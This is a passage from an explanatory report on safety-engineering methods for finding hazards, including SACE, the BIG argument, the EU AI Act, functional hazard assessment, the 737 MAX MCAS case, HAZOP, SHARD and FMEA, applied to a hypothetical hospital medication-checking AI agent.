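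Stage 2 starts from two Stage 1 documents: a model of the operational domain, meaning the places, conditions and people that the system should be able to handle, and a description of the scenarios in which it will operate. Analysts break each scenario into steps and find the points at which the system has to make a decision. For each decision, they list the options and judge the outcome of each option under different combinations of the actual situation and the system's representation of it. The stage produces a report on the decisions, a list of hazardous scenarios, a report on how analysts validated the list, and an argument that the list is adequate.

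In one worked example, a robot with an object in its path can carry on, slow down, steer round the object, or stop and wait. If the robot hasn't detected the object, carrying on causes a collision. The example also lists stopping as a possible obstruction. In another example, a car wrongly detects a cyclist on a roundabout and stops for no reason, so the car behind may hit it. *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, a shorter piece of York guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, covers this type of case in its general instruction to consider both normal and deviant behaviour, including behaviour that is harmless in itself but provokes somebody else into doing something dangerous.

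The hospital could draw up the same table for its agent. An order is either dangerous or safe, the agent believes it is either dangerous or safe, and the agent can pass, flag or hold it, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 rows. In one row, the order is safe, but the agent believes it is dangerous and holds it. The table therefore includes the wrongful hold without anyone having to think of it first, which is an advantage over negating the objective "hold every dangerous order".

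The table can still miss hazards if its categories leave out something that affects safety. For example, a delay may look harmless until analysts add whether the drug is urgent, which doubles the table to 24 rows. SACE describes the same difficulty with the operational domain, where analysts overlook differences that affect safety if they include too little detail, and have more combinations than they can analyse if they include too much.

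Hawkins and colleagues leave the system's belief out of the final list because they treat it as only a possible cause. Each entry consists of a scenario, a state of the surroundings and a decision. In the hospital example, the scenario might be that the agent is checking an order, the state that the patient has sepsis and the drug is correct, and the decision to put the order on hold. At this stage, it doesn't matter whether a software fault or a poor judgement led to the hold.

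In Stage 6, analysts use the same model of the operational domain and the system's design at a given level of detail. They look for ways the system could behave dangerously in some conditions even if it meets every safety requirement, and they examine the known limits and failure modes of the chosen components. They produce a safety analysis report, a justification of the design, any new safety requirements, and an argument that the design manages its hazardous failures acceptably. If engineers change the design to address a failure, they have to repeat the analysis in case the change has introduced another.

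In SACE's example, the cameras on a passenger shuttle work badly in strong, low sunlight, so the shuttle may drive too close to the footpath. Analysts could anticipate the shuttle driving too close, but they could hardly have predicted this cause before somebody chose the cameras. The hospital's faulty laboratory link also belongs in Stage 6, because the fault depends on how a programmer built the link.

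The two stages differ mainly in what analysts know. In Stage 2 they know what the system will do and where, and in Stage 6 they also know how engineers intend to build it. The stages don't separate standing hazards from failure-induced ones, because Stage 2 already includes wrong decisions, and many of those are failures in the sense that Avižienis and colleagues use. Design work can reveal hazards that Stage 2 missed, and the analysts then have to go back and update the list.

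SACE has limits that matter for an AI agent. It covers only the work before deployment and only one system at a time, so a hospital that runs several agents would get little help with how they affect one another. SACE also acknowledges that nobody can list every scenario in an open environment such as a city street, and a hazard in an unlisted scenario goes unassessed. Simulation might find some of these scenarios, but *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) points out that SACE encourages simulation while offering little guidance on how to do it.

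#### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) fits these methods into a larger structure. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The top-level argument is ethical and is about who benefits from a system and who bears its risks. It is supported by a safety argument for the whole system, which is supported in turn by arguments about the AI models inside it, whether single-purpose or general-purpose. The argument for a single-purpose model can draw on one for the general-purpose model it is built on. The medication agent would probably need both of these model arguments.

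Their clearest hazard list, for a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires and alert the emergency services, has two entries. The first is that the services miss a fire, which the satellite can contribute to by failing to detect it. The second is a false alert, which may send crews to the wrong place when a real fire needs them. The list therefore includes both a standing hazard, the fire, and a failure-induced one, the false alert.

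Each has its own safety requirements. The system must identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures, locate them to within 200 metres, and inform the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting. It must not raise more false alerts than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. This limit is based on current practice, not on how much harm false alerts cause, so meeting it shows only that the new system is no worse than the existing one at avoiding them. Checking the limit is still useful, because developers have to run the network on images without fires.

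Habli and colleagues also give an example of a system that could cause harm while working as intended. In intensive care, a nurse should have a written prescription before starting an infusion, but in an emergency a doctor may ask for the infusion at once and write the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first would prevent this, and the patient might have to wait. An analysis of malfunctions or a test of the system's accuracy would probably miss this problem. Researchers found the practice by studying how staff actually give infusions.

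### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses failure for another purpose, to decide which AI systems are "high-risk" and must meet strict rules. One way to qualify is to be a safety component of a product. Article 3(14), as quoted on the European Commission's AI Act help site, defines this as a component that fulfils a safety function or one "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers" people or property.

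In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I*, which cover this part of the law. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the draft lets a system meet the definition through either its purpose or the consequences of its failure. The medication agent meets the first test, because the hospital uses it to prevent harm. Software that adjusts a factory robot's speed to save electricity has no safety purpose, but it would meet the second test if its failure could swing the robot's arm into a worker. *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, reports that most smart-home appliances meet neither test, because they exist for comfort or efficiency and their failure results in a cold room or a higher bill.

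A safety component is high-risk under this route only if the product also falls under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party safety assessment. The definition therefore determines who has duties under the Act, but not which hazards they must list. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks. That wording presumably covers foreseeable failures, although Article 9 does not name them.

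The draft guidelines create no new obligations, as Ahmadi and Haas (2026) note, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The draft refers to later dates proposed in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives these dates as 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components, and 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately.

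### How far the fields agree

All of these fields include hazards caused by the system's own failures, not just hazards that would exist without it. ISO 21448 leaves out malfunctions only because ISO 26262 already covers them. The first analysis in IEC 61508 is the closest to the hospital's narrow list because it leaves out the safety functions, but the standard later requires engineers to limit how often those functions fail dangerously.

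The agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they borrow from one another. ISO's machinery committee drew on Guide 51, and the defence guidance cites both IEC 61508 and ARP 4761. Richard Hawkins and Ibrahim Habli worked on all three York documents. The history of the car standards is better evidence, because the car industry started with a list of only malfunctions and found that it had to add to the list.

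The texts differ more on what else belongs on the list. ISO 26262 leaves out harm from a system working normally, while the standards for machinery, medicine and defence include it. The texts also differ in force, since a manufacturer must meet the requirements in ISO 12100 and ISO 14971 to claim compliance, but a developer is free to ignore York's guidance. Even the strict clauses leave a lot to judgement. For example, ISO 12100 requires designers to find "reasonably foreseeable" hazards, and two competent teams could easily foresee different ones.

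## Asking how each function could fail

A requirement to find foreseeable hazards doesn't specify how to find them. Aviation engineers usually start with *functional hazard assessment*. They list what an aircraft or one of its systems is supposed to do, ask how each function could fail, and grade the consequences. They can begin before anyone has designed the equipment, because they can consider what would happen if the brakes didn't slow the aircraft without knowing which valve might cause that failure.

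The current instructions are in SAE's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), the latest revision of the standard from which EUROCONTROL took its older method. SAE, an engineering society, wrote them mainly for civil aircraft but notes that the process may suit many other applications. Manufacturers who have to satisfy the US Federal Aviation Administration can also follow its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes the same method. Certification of aircraft systems centres on this assessment, according to *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026).

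### From a function to a target

The British defence guidance on ASEMS Online includes an example, adapted from ARP 4761, in which an aircraft has six top-level functions, such as controlling thrust, controlling the flight path and controlling the aircraft on the ground. Analysts divide these into smaller functions. For instance, controlling the aircraft on the ground includes slowing it down.

Analysts then ask how each function could fail. The FAA defines failure to include both loss of function and malfunction, so they have to look for both. When the function is to slow an aircraft, the aircraft might not slow down at all, slow down too little, or brake when nobody wants it to. For functions that produce information, EUROCONTROL's *Identification of Failure Modes, External Events and Hazards* also separates detected errors from undetected ones. A controller will ignore a screen that shows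 an aircraft 3,000 metres below sea level, but an altitude that is wrong by 300 metres looks normal.

Aviation calls the result a *failure condition*, its nearest equivalent to a hazard. Analysts trace its effects in each phase of use, because the same failure can be harmless in one phase and deadly in another. It also matters whether the crew know about it. In the defence example, a total loss of braking gets four different grades:

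| Phase | Do the crew know? | Effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | No | The aircraft overruns the runway at high speed | Catastrophic |
| Landing | Yes | The crew choose a more suitable airport, warn its emergency services and prepare the passengers | Hazardous |
| Taxiing | No | The aircraft hits a building, a vehicle or another aircraft at low speed | Major |
| Taxiing | Yes | The crew steer clear of obstacles | No safety effect |

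(The original labels all four rows as failures without a warning, but two of them make sense only if the crew know.)

Each grade has a limit on how often the failure condition may occur. The FAA's scale follows, with the limits in orders of magnitude.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---:|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
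| Major | Distress and possibly injuries, or significantly more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The figure of one in a billion is partly a convention. EUROCONTROL's manual *Functional Hazard Assessment* quotes the reasoning from the European aircraft rules. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore wanted new aircraft to have no more than one serious accident caused by their systems per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided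 the limit equally among them, which allows each one to occur once per billion flight hours.

Like the hospital's even split, this works only if the list is complete. If an aircraft really had 200 catastrophic failure conditions, each could meet its target and the total risk could still be double the intended limit.

Meeting the number is not enough for the FAA if experience shows that the failure can happen. Designers must also assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and must generally ensure that no single failure is catastrophic.

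Air traffic control uses almost the same steps. According to EUROCONTROL's manual, analysts should take them before anyone decides whether a person, a procedure or a machine will perform each function. The manual's five severity classes run from accidents (class 1) to events with no immediate effect on safety (class 5). The class depends on how many aircraft are exposed, how fast the situation develops, whether controllers have a fallback, and how long the failure lasts. In one example, losing a function for less than ten seconds is class 4, for up to two minutes is class 3, and for up to ten minutes is class 2.

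For an organisation that provides air traffic control, the manual recommends limits of one accident per billion flight hours, one serious incident per million, one major incident per 100,000 and one significant incident per 1,000. The first figure looks the same as the FAA's but is stricter in that it covers all the accidents that the organisation's hazards might cause, while the FAA's applies to each failure condition separately.

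EUROCONTROL also found that a list of functions doesn't lead analysts to every hazard. The manual describes a study of a large airport where taxiing aircraft would cross a runway in use and a system would warn of intruders. Two brainstorming sessions and a search of incident databases produced about 100 hazards. Some were obvious failures of a function, such as a late warning, but others were less obvious, such as a pilot getting lost among complicated taxiways and entering the runway by accident. The largest risks were of this second type, and even a perfect warning system and a perfect controller would not have reduced them much. The airport later chose a simpler layout with fewer crossings and no warning system. The manual doesn't name the airport, but the case closely resembles Mehadhebi's account of Schiphol and may be the same one, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

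The manual therefore recommends brainstorming as well as going through the functions, and doing the brainstorming first, since people who have just worked on functional failures tend to keep thinking of them. If the hospital followed this advice, it would ask nurses and pharmacists what worries them before showing them a table.

### Three rows for the medication agent

The agent's only functions are to check, flag and hold. Three rows of its assessment might look like this, with severity classes borrowed from the FAA.

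| Function | Failure condition | Situation | Effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Unwanted hold | Urgent antibiotic for sepsis, at night | Treatment starts late and the patient may die | Hazardous |
| Hold | Unwanted hold | Routine cholesterol tablet, by day | The patient takes the tablet a few hours late | No safety effect |
| Flag and hold | Total loss for a month, with no alarm | Whole hospital | Harm to about seven patients whom the agent would have protected | Catastrophic if two of them die |

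The first two rows describe the same failure in different situations. If a hospital used a single row for "unwanted hold", it would have to treat delayed cholesterol tablets and delayed antibiotics as equally serious, which would exaggerate the harm from the tablets or understate the harm from the antibiotics.

The figure of seven patients in the third row comes from the earlier calculation that the agent prevents 85 harmful events a year. If staff noticed the loss within an hour, the chance that it harmed anyone would be about one in a hundred. The alarm that alerts staff when the agent stops is therefore also a safety function and needs its own rows. The FAA likewise treats the loss of a cockpit failure warning as a failure condition in itself. It classifies that loss as at least "major" unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, and it also asks manufacturers to assess false alarms.

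Aviation's probability targets are harder to transfer than its severity classes. Suppose the hospital's doctors place 10,000 urgent orders a year. If the hospital applied aviation's limit for a hazardous condition per order instead of per flight hour, it would allow one wrongful hold on an urgent order every 1,000 years. No hospital could test a language model enough to show that it met this limit. The hospital's own limit, based on the harm it could tolerate, is 50 wrongful holds a year, or one in 200 urgent orders. A test on a few thousand urgent orders could check whether the model meets that limit.

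It may seem odd to give a trained model a failure probability at all. Aviation has traditionally set such probabilities only for hardware, which wears out. A software mistake is there from the start, so developers have to follow a more rigorous process the more severe the possible effects are. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how a probability can still make sense for a model that no longer learns. Such a model always gives the same answer to the same input, so it gets each input either always right or always wrong. How often it fails depends on how often it meets the inputs that it gets wrong:

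probability of failure = sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong

Suppose the agent wrongly holds every large morphine dose ordered for a dying patient. If these orders are one in 500 at the hospital, they add 0.2 percentage points to the agent's failure probability. At a hospice they might be one in five, and the same agent would fail on at least 20% of orders. The hospital therefore can't simply adopt a failure rate measured elsewhere. Many language models also give different answers to the same input, so each input needs its own probability of a wrong answer.

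Pai's example is a neural network that recognises "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the cockpit can warn the pilots. An earlier assessment rated both failure conditions, a lost warning and a malfunctioning one, as minor, with a limit of one failure in 1,000 flight hours. A fault-tree analysis and an adjustment for an average of two signs per flight then gave the component that contains the network a target of two failures in 10,000 flights. The target is lenient because pilots are supposed to look for the signs themselves, and the network is only a backup in case they get distracted.

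The first row for the hospital's agent involves a similar judgement. Analysts will rate an unwanted hold as a minor problem if they assume that a pharmacist will release the antibiotic within ten minutes, but as potentially fatal if they assume that the pharmacist might be busy. Boeing made this kind of judgement about the 737 MAX.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counteract this. MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if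 the measured angle stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines how Boeing assessed this function. Boeing's functional hazard assessment listed "uncommanded MCAS" activation, in which MCAS acts when it shouldn't, and included a case where it moved the stabiliser as far as it could. For normal flight, Boeing rated this as "major", two classes below catastrophic.

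The rating depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed they would easily recognise the movement, because the trim wheel beside them would turn, the control column would get heavier and the nose would drop. They would then immediately correct the aircraft's trim and, if the movement continued, follow a memorised procedure and switch off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its aircraft, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance.

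Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. But it did not simulate any of the faults that might make MCAS do this. A faulty angle sensor, for example, can also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator had to deal with the moving stabiliser but none of these warnings. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots evaluate the hazard in the simulator again, and kept the rating.

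On 29 October 2018, the left angle sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The stick shaker started as the aircraft took off. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully correct. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 was wrong by more than 50 degrees. The crew apparently switched off the stabiliser motor, but the nose was already trimmed down and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that they later switched the motor back on. MCAS then trimmed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

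A different crew had faced the same sensor fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They switched the motor off and on again, and when the problem returned, they left it off and flew on by hand. So pilots could do what Boeing expected, but even this crew did it only after several nose-down movements. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from Boeing's assumptions, and concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect them. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports for the flights, but it read parts of Boeing's safety analysis directly.

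If Boeing had rated unwanted MCAS activation as catastrophic, it would have needed a different design, because one faulty sensor could trigger the activation and the principle is that no single failure may be catastrophic. The FAA's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists the reliance on a single sensor as a safety issue, along with the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also identifies the single sensor as a vulnerability. A reviewer who checked only whether Boeing's list of hazards was complete would have found unwanted MCAS activation on it and raised no objection.

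Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, manufacturers should check that a warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to act in time. They should also consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. But the FAA still doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If a warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, analysts may assume the crew will respond correctly. The FAA therefore still accepts part of the reasoning behind the MCAS rating, but with more checks than before.

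The hospital could easily make Boeing's mistake. To test how quickly pharmacists release a wrongful hold, it might put random holds on correct orders and time the response. But if a real wrongful hold came from a wrong kidney result sent over the faulty laboratory link, the same result would appear on the pharmacist's screen, perhaps with a kidney warning from another program. The hold would look right, and the pharmacist might spend the hour looking for a different antibiotic. A useful test would put the wrong kidney result into a copy of the record system, so that the hold, the pharmacist's screen and any other warnings all reflect it.

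### Systems without a fixed list of functions

Functional hazard assessment can only start once somebody has listed the functions, which isn't straightforward even for aircraft. In *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center point out that ARP4761A specifies what the finished table should contain but gives very little detail on how to identify functions, so different experts often produce different lists. New types of aircraft make this harder. A drone that fights wildfires might need different functions on each flight, watching the fire on one and delivering supplies on the next. A crash over a city is also much more serious than one over empty land. Mbaye and colleagues warn that a poor assessment leads to the wrong safety requirements, and engineers can then test a system rigorously against those requirements without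 making it safe.

A general-purpose language model is harder still to analyse, because it has no list of missions. Its developers trained it to respond to almost any text, so the only function they could list for certain is "respond". The obvious failure condition is "responds wrongly", but nobody can assign that a single severity, because it covers both a harmless mistake about a film and a mistake about an insulin dose that could kill someone.

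One solution is to list the functions of each deployment instead. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) does this for driverless vehicles in a depot. The analysts applied four prompts (loss, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent) to each functional requirement and identified eight hazards. They assessed these at two speed ranges, up to 25 miles an hour, with and without restrictions on where people could walk. The list is manageable because the vehicles do a limited job in a limited area.

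The medication agent also has a limited job, but the model inside it can do much more. The software around the model keeps the agent's list of functions short. The agent can't cancel an order because the ordering system rejects that command from it. A written instruction not to cancel orders would be much weaker, since the model might not follow it. The hospital should therefore list everything the agent's account can do, including things nobody wants it to do. If an engineer gave the account permission to edit whole patient records because that was quicker to set up, "edit allergies" belongs on the list, and the analysts have to ask what happens if the agent deletes an allergy.

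This works less well for text. Suppose each flag has a reply box, and a doctor uses it to ask what dose would be safe. If the agent answers, it has given dosing advice, which isn't one of its listed functions. One of EUROCONTROL's prompts, "used beyond intent", covers uses that a system's designers never considered. Analysts who applied it might think of dosing advice, but they couldn't think of everything a doctor might ask. The hospital could remove the reply box and limit the agent to prewritten warnings. The list would then be finite again, but the agent would be less useful. Some tools would be pointless if limited this way. The ability to write and run programs, for example, is a single entry on a list of permissions, but its possible effects are practically endless.

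Separate lists also miss failures that affect many deployments at once. Suppose 300 hospitals use agents built on the same model, and an update makes the model too cautious about one common antibiotic. All 300 agents might start holding it on the same morning. Each hospital may have included wrongful holds in its assessment and planned to send urgent patients to another hospital if its own pharmacy can't cope, but that plan fails if every pharmacy has the same problem. The FAA warns manufacturers about the equivalent problem inside an aircraft, where failures that are minor or major individually can be catastrophic in combination. It tells them to start from the whole aircraft and look for shared causes. The developer of a shared model is best placed to do this, but it may not know what most of its customers use the model for.

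## Tracing deviations and faulty parts

Functional hazard assessment needs only a list of functions. Once engineers have drawn a design, they can search it for hazards in more detail, mostly with three methods. A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) examines what flows between the parts of the design. *Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts with the ways each part can fail and works up to the consequences. *Fault tree analysis* starts with a known hazard and works down to its causes.

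### HAZOP

The chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the mid-1960s to check designs for new plants. As Pumfrey (1999) describes in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, a team of about six people goes through a diagram of the plant's pipes and instruments, pipe by pipe. The team includes the designers, the people who will install, run and maintain the plant, and at least one outside expert, whose main job is to suggest what might go wrong.

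For each pipe, the team lists the properties that matter, such as flow, pressure and temperature. It then combines each property with a set of *guide words* to suggest ways the plant could deviate from the design. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what it would do to the plant, and whether the existing protection is good enough. A deviation is a safety problem only if it has both a plausible cause and a hazardous effect. The team produces a table of deviations, causes and consequences, and a list of design changes. Most teams now record the harmless deviations too, with the reason for accepting each one.

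In one of Pumfrey's examples, a pump moves a hydrocarbon from storage to a settling tank that feeds a reactor. "No flow" could mean that the storage is empty or the pump has failed. The reactor would then run short, so the team asks for a low-level alarm on the tank. "More flow" could mean that a valve has stuck or that someone has left a bypass open. The tank would overfill, so the team asks for a high-level alarm and a procedure for locking the bypass.

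The hospital can apply the same guide words to the blood-test results that travel from the laboratory to the medication agent.

| Guide word | In a chemical plant | Results on their way to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing flows | No results arrive |
| More | The pressure is too high | One result arrives twice, and the agent treats it as two tests |
| Less | The temperature is too low | Only the latest result arrives, so the agent can't tell that the kidneys are getting worse |
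| As well as | There is water in the oil | Another patient's results arrive too |
| Part of | One ingredient of a mixture is missing | A number arrives without its unit |
| Reverse | The liquid flows backwards | The agent overwrites the laboratory's records |
| Other than | The plant is shutting down or under maintenance | A technician's test data arrives as if it came from a patient |
| Late | A valve opens too late | A result arrives after the agent has checked the order |

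The first seven guide words are the usual ones for process plants. "Late" comes from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification* (2010), which adds "early", "late", "before" and "after" for airports and air traffic control. Teams following the guidance should explore a hazard even if an alarm or other protection already covers it.

The "reverse" row is the least obvious. Nobody wants the agent to write to the laboratory's records, so a list of its functions would not include writing to them. A team that reaches this row has to ask whether the link really works in only one direction.

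### SHARD, a version for software

Pumfrey adapted HAZOP for computer systems and called the result SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). Analysts follow information instead of liquids, treating each message as a service that should deliver a particular value at a particular time. They use five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. Pumfrey based these on an existing classification of computer failures but had to add "commission", which means a message arriving when none should. Without it, analysts would miss unneeded holds, just as they would if they negated "hold every dangerous order".

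Analysts work from a diagram of the software's data flows. They start with the system's outputs and trace back to its inputs, so by the time they reach an internal message they already know which output errors are dangerous. For each deviation in a message, they consider three kinds of cause: the message's sender or channel fails, the sender receives bad data, or something instructs the sender to do the wrong thing. They record the effects, whether anyone could detect the deviation, and any change the design needs.

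The hospital could apply SHARD to the message that a pharmacist's computer sends to release a hold.

| Guide word | Deviation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The pharmacist clicks "release" but the message never arrives | The antibiotic stays on hold while the pharmacist thinks the nurse can give it |
| Commission | A release arrives that no pharmacist sent | The nurse can give a dangerous combination |
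| Early | The release arrives before the hold it should cancel | The ordering system discards the release and then applies the hold |
| Late | The release arrives two hours after the click | The patient with sepsis gets the antibiotic too late |
| Value | The release names the wrong order | The antibiotic stays on hold, and a dangerous order may go through |

The hospital's functional assessment contained none of these rows, because releasing a hold is the pharmacist's job and not one of the agent's functions. Pumfrey recommends following information partly because designers, who usually think in terms of functions, may then see something new.

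One kind of deviation can also turn into another as it spreads. Suppose a new kidney result never reaches the patient's record, which is an omission. The agent finds last week's result there and approves a dose based on it that would have been right last week. The omission has now become a wrong value, which is harder to notice than a blank because last week's number looks normal.

Pumfrey tested SHARD mainly with the defence company British Aerospace. In one trial, the team studied an interlock that was supposed to stop two launchers at opposite ends of a frigate from firing missiles at the same time. Pumfrey led the first day's meeting without already knowing the system. The team soon identified the backup data link and the switch to it as weak points. The company had already raised concerns about both in its own analyses. Another trial found a problem that the project's developers had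 discovered only when they tested the equipment. The analysis cost less than a twenty-fifth as much as the redesign that followed, though Pumfrey warns that this one find distorts the cost comparison. The trials show that the method can find real problems, but they did not measure what share of such problems it finds.

Pumfrey also compared two researchers working together with one working alone. The lone researcher ran out of ideas or got stuck in detail, and both researchers then spent almost as long reviewing the work as they would have spent doing it together. A hospital that gives the whole table to one engineer may therefore save little time.

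### Guide words for learned parts

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP and FMEA among the strategies developers can use for systems built on language models. Other researchers have adapted the methods for parts that learn from data.

One result is HILLS, which Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, tried out on an underwater robot. The robot has to find a dock and steer itself in, using a camera and a neural network that recognises objects. HILLS divides the analysis into three levels:

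- **The whole system.** The deviation "no action" covers a camera that sends no data. The robot may then drift off course, so the researchers suggest a second guidance system that uses sound.
- **The development of the model.** "Wrong label" covers people who mislabel training images, which makes the network less accurate. At this level "less" and "more" refer to amounts of data instead of liquid.
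- **The inside of the model.** Analysts treat each layer of a small network, or each block of layers in a large one, as a part with its own function. "Wrong extracting" covers a block that picks out the wrong features of an image.

Qi and colleagues also introduce new guide words, including "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed". "Perturbed" covers attacks, such as tampering with the training data. Problems on the two lower levels count only as "latent hazards", because a wrong label can't cause harm until the robot acts on what the network learned from it.

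The top two levels produce specific problems that a team can act on. The lowest is less convincing. One of its entries lists too few layers as the cause, "wrong outputs" as the problem and more layers as the remedy. This is general advice about neural networks and has little to do with docking. Connecting the levels is also difficult. The researchers look for matching guide words, but acknowledge that experts may choose different words for the same cause. They suggest a probability model as an alternative, but its numbers are only illustrative.

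A hospital that rents a language model usually can't examine its training data or layers, so it would have to leave much of the lower two levels to the developer. But it can apply the guide words to what it adds itself. For example, applying "part of" to the agent's written instructions might reveal that they give dose limits for adults but not for children.

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) offers another set of guide words, and adapts HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees to a driverless vehicle that carries materials around a factory. Analysts can use the guide words to identify failures such as mistaking a shiny floor for open space ("misinterpretation"), squeezing past an obstacle ("overconfidence") and getting worse as the factory changes ("drift"). Chambers is a scientist at the Health and Safety Executive, the UK's workplace safety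 regulator, but the proposal is not necessarily the regulator's policy.

Words such as "overconfidence" and "drift" are good prompts, but they describe causes, while the old words, such as "no", "more" and "late", describe what an observer would see, whatever the cause. Overconfidence and drift could both lead the vehicle to drive too close to somebody, so a team that uses these words will probably list the same hazard several times with different causes. That does no harm if the team merges the entries, and it may help people who know little about AI think of causes they would otherwise miss.

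### FMEA

FMEA starts from a system's parts, using a diagram of the system and a list of the ways each part can fail. Analysts take one failure at a time and record in a table its immediate effect, its final effect on the whole system, how anyone would detect it, and what protection exists. If they also grade how serious and how likely each failure is, the method is called FMECA, where the C stands for criticality.

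The lists can include very specific failures, such as a radio stuck transmitting. The Civil Aviation Authority also gives five general failure modes: a part operates too soon or unexpectedly, fails to stop, fails to operate when needed, operates with errors, or fails while operating.

The analysis needs to separate a part's failure modes because some can be harmless and others disastrous. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) illustrates this with two amplifiers connected side by side, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. In 90% of failures, the amplifier goes dead and the other one keeps working. In 5%, it short-circuits and brings down the whole system. The remaining 5% covers 28 rarer failure modes, which the analysts cautiously treat as equally bad. If every failure brought the system down, the chance of losing it would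 be about 2 in 1,000. Counting only the dangerous failure modes gives 2 × 10% × 1 in 1,000, or 2 in 10,000.

For the medication agent, two rows might look like this.

| Part | Failure mode | Immediate effect | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory link | Swaps two patients' kidney results | The healthy patient's record shows failing kidneys, and the other patient's record shows healthy ones | The agent wrongly holds the first patient's antibiotic and lets through an overdose for the second |
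| Alarm that reports when the agent has stopped | Stays silent | None while the agent is running | None, unless the agent also stops |

The first row shows the advantage of working upwards. Someone investigating the wrongful hold would find the swapped result and might stop there. An analyst who starts with the swap has to follow both results and so finds the second patient, who is in more danger because no hold draws attention to the mistake.

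FMEA's main weakness is that it considers one failure at a time. The silent alarm in the second row looks harmless because it matters only when something else also fails. Stamatelatos and colleagues also warn that teams can end up just filling in the form.

The language model needs a row too, which is harder to write. Engineers know from experience how amplifiers fail, but no comparable list of failures exists for language models. Some safety engineers also object that methods built around faulty parts don't suit AI at all. Chambers suggests failure modes such as contaminated training data and attacks on the system's inputs. These are causes of mistakes, so the hospital would still have to work out which mistakes they lead to.

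### Why the risk priority number misleads

To rank the failures in a table with hundreds of rows, many teams use a *risk priority number*. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three ratings. Chambers does this for the factory vehicle.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
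| The vision system misreads its surroundings | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| Contaminated training data | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| The path planner can't settle on a route | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| An attack on the sensors | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

The attack ranks last, although it is the only failure with the highest possible severity and could make the vehicle miss a real obstacle. Failure of the path planner ranks higher, but Chambers lists its effects as poor routes, erratic movements and longer journeys.

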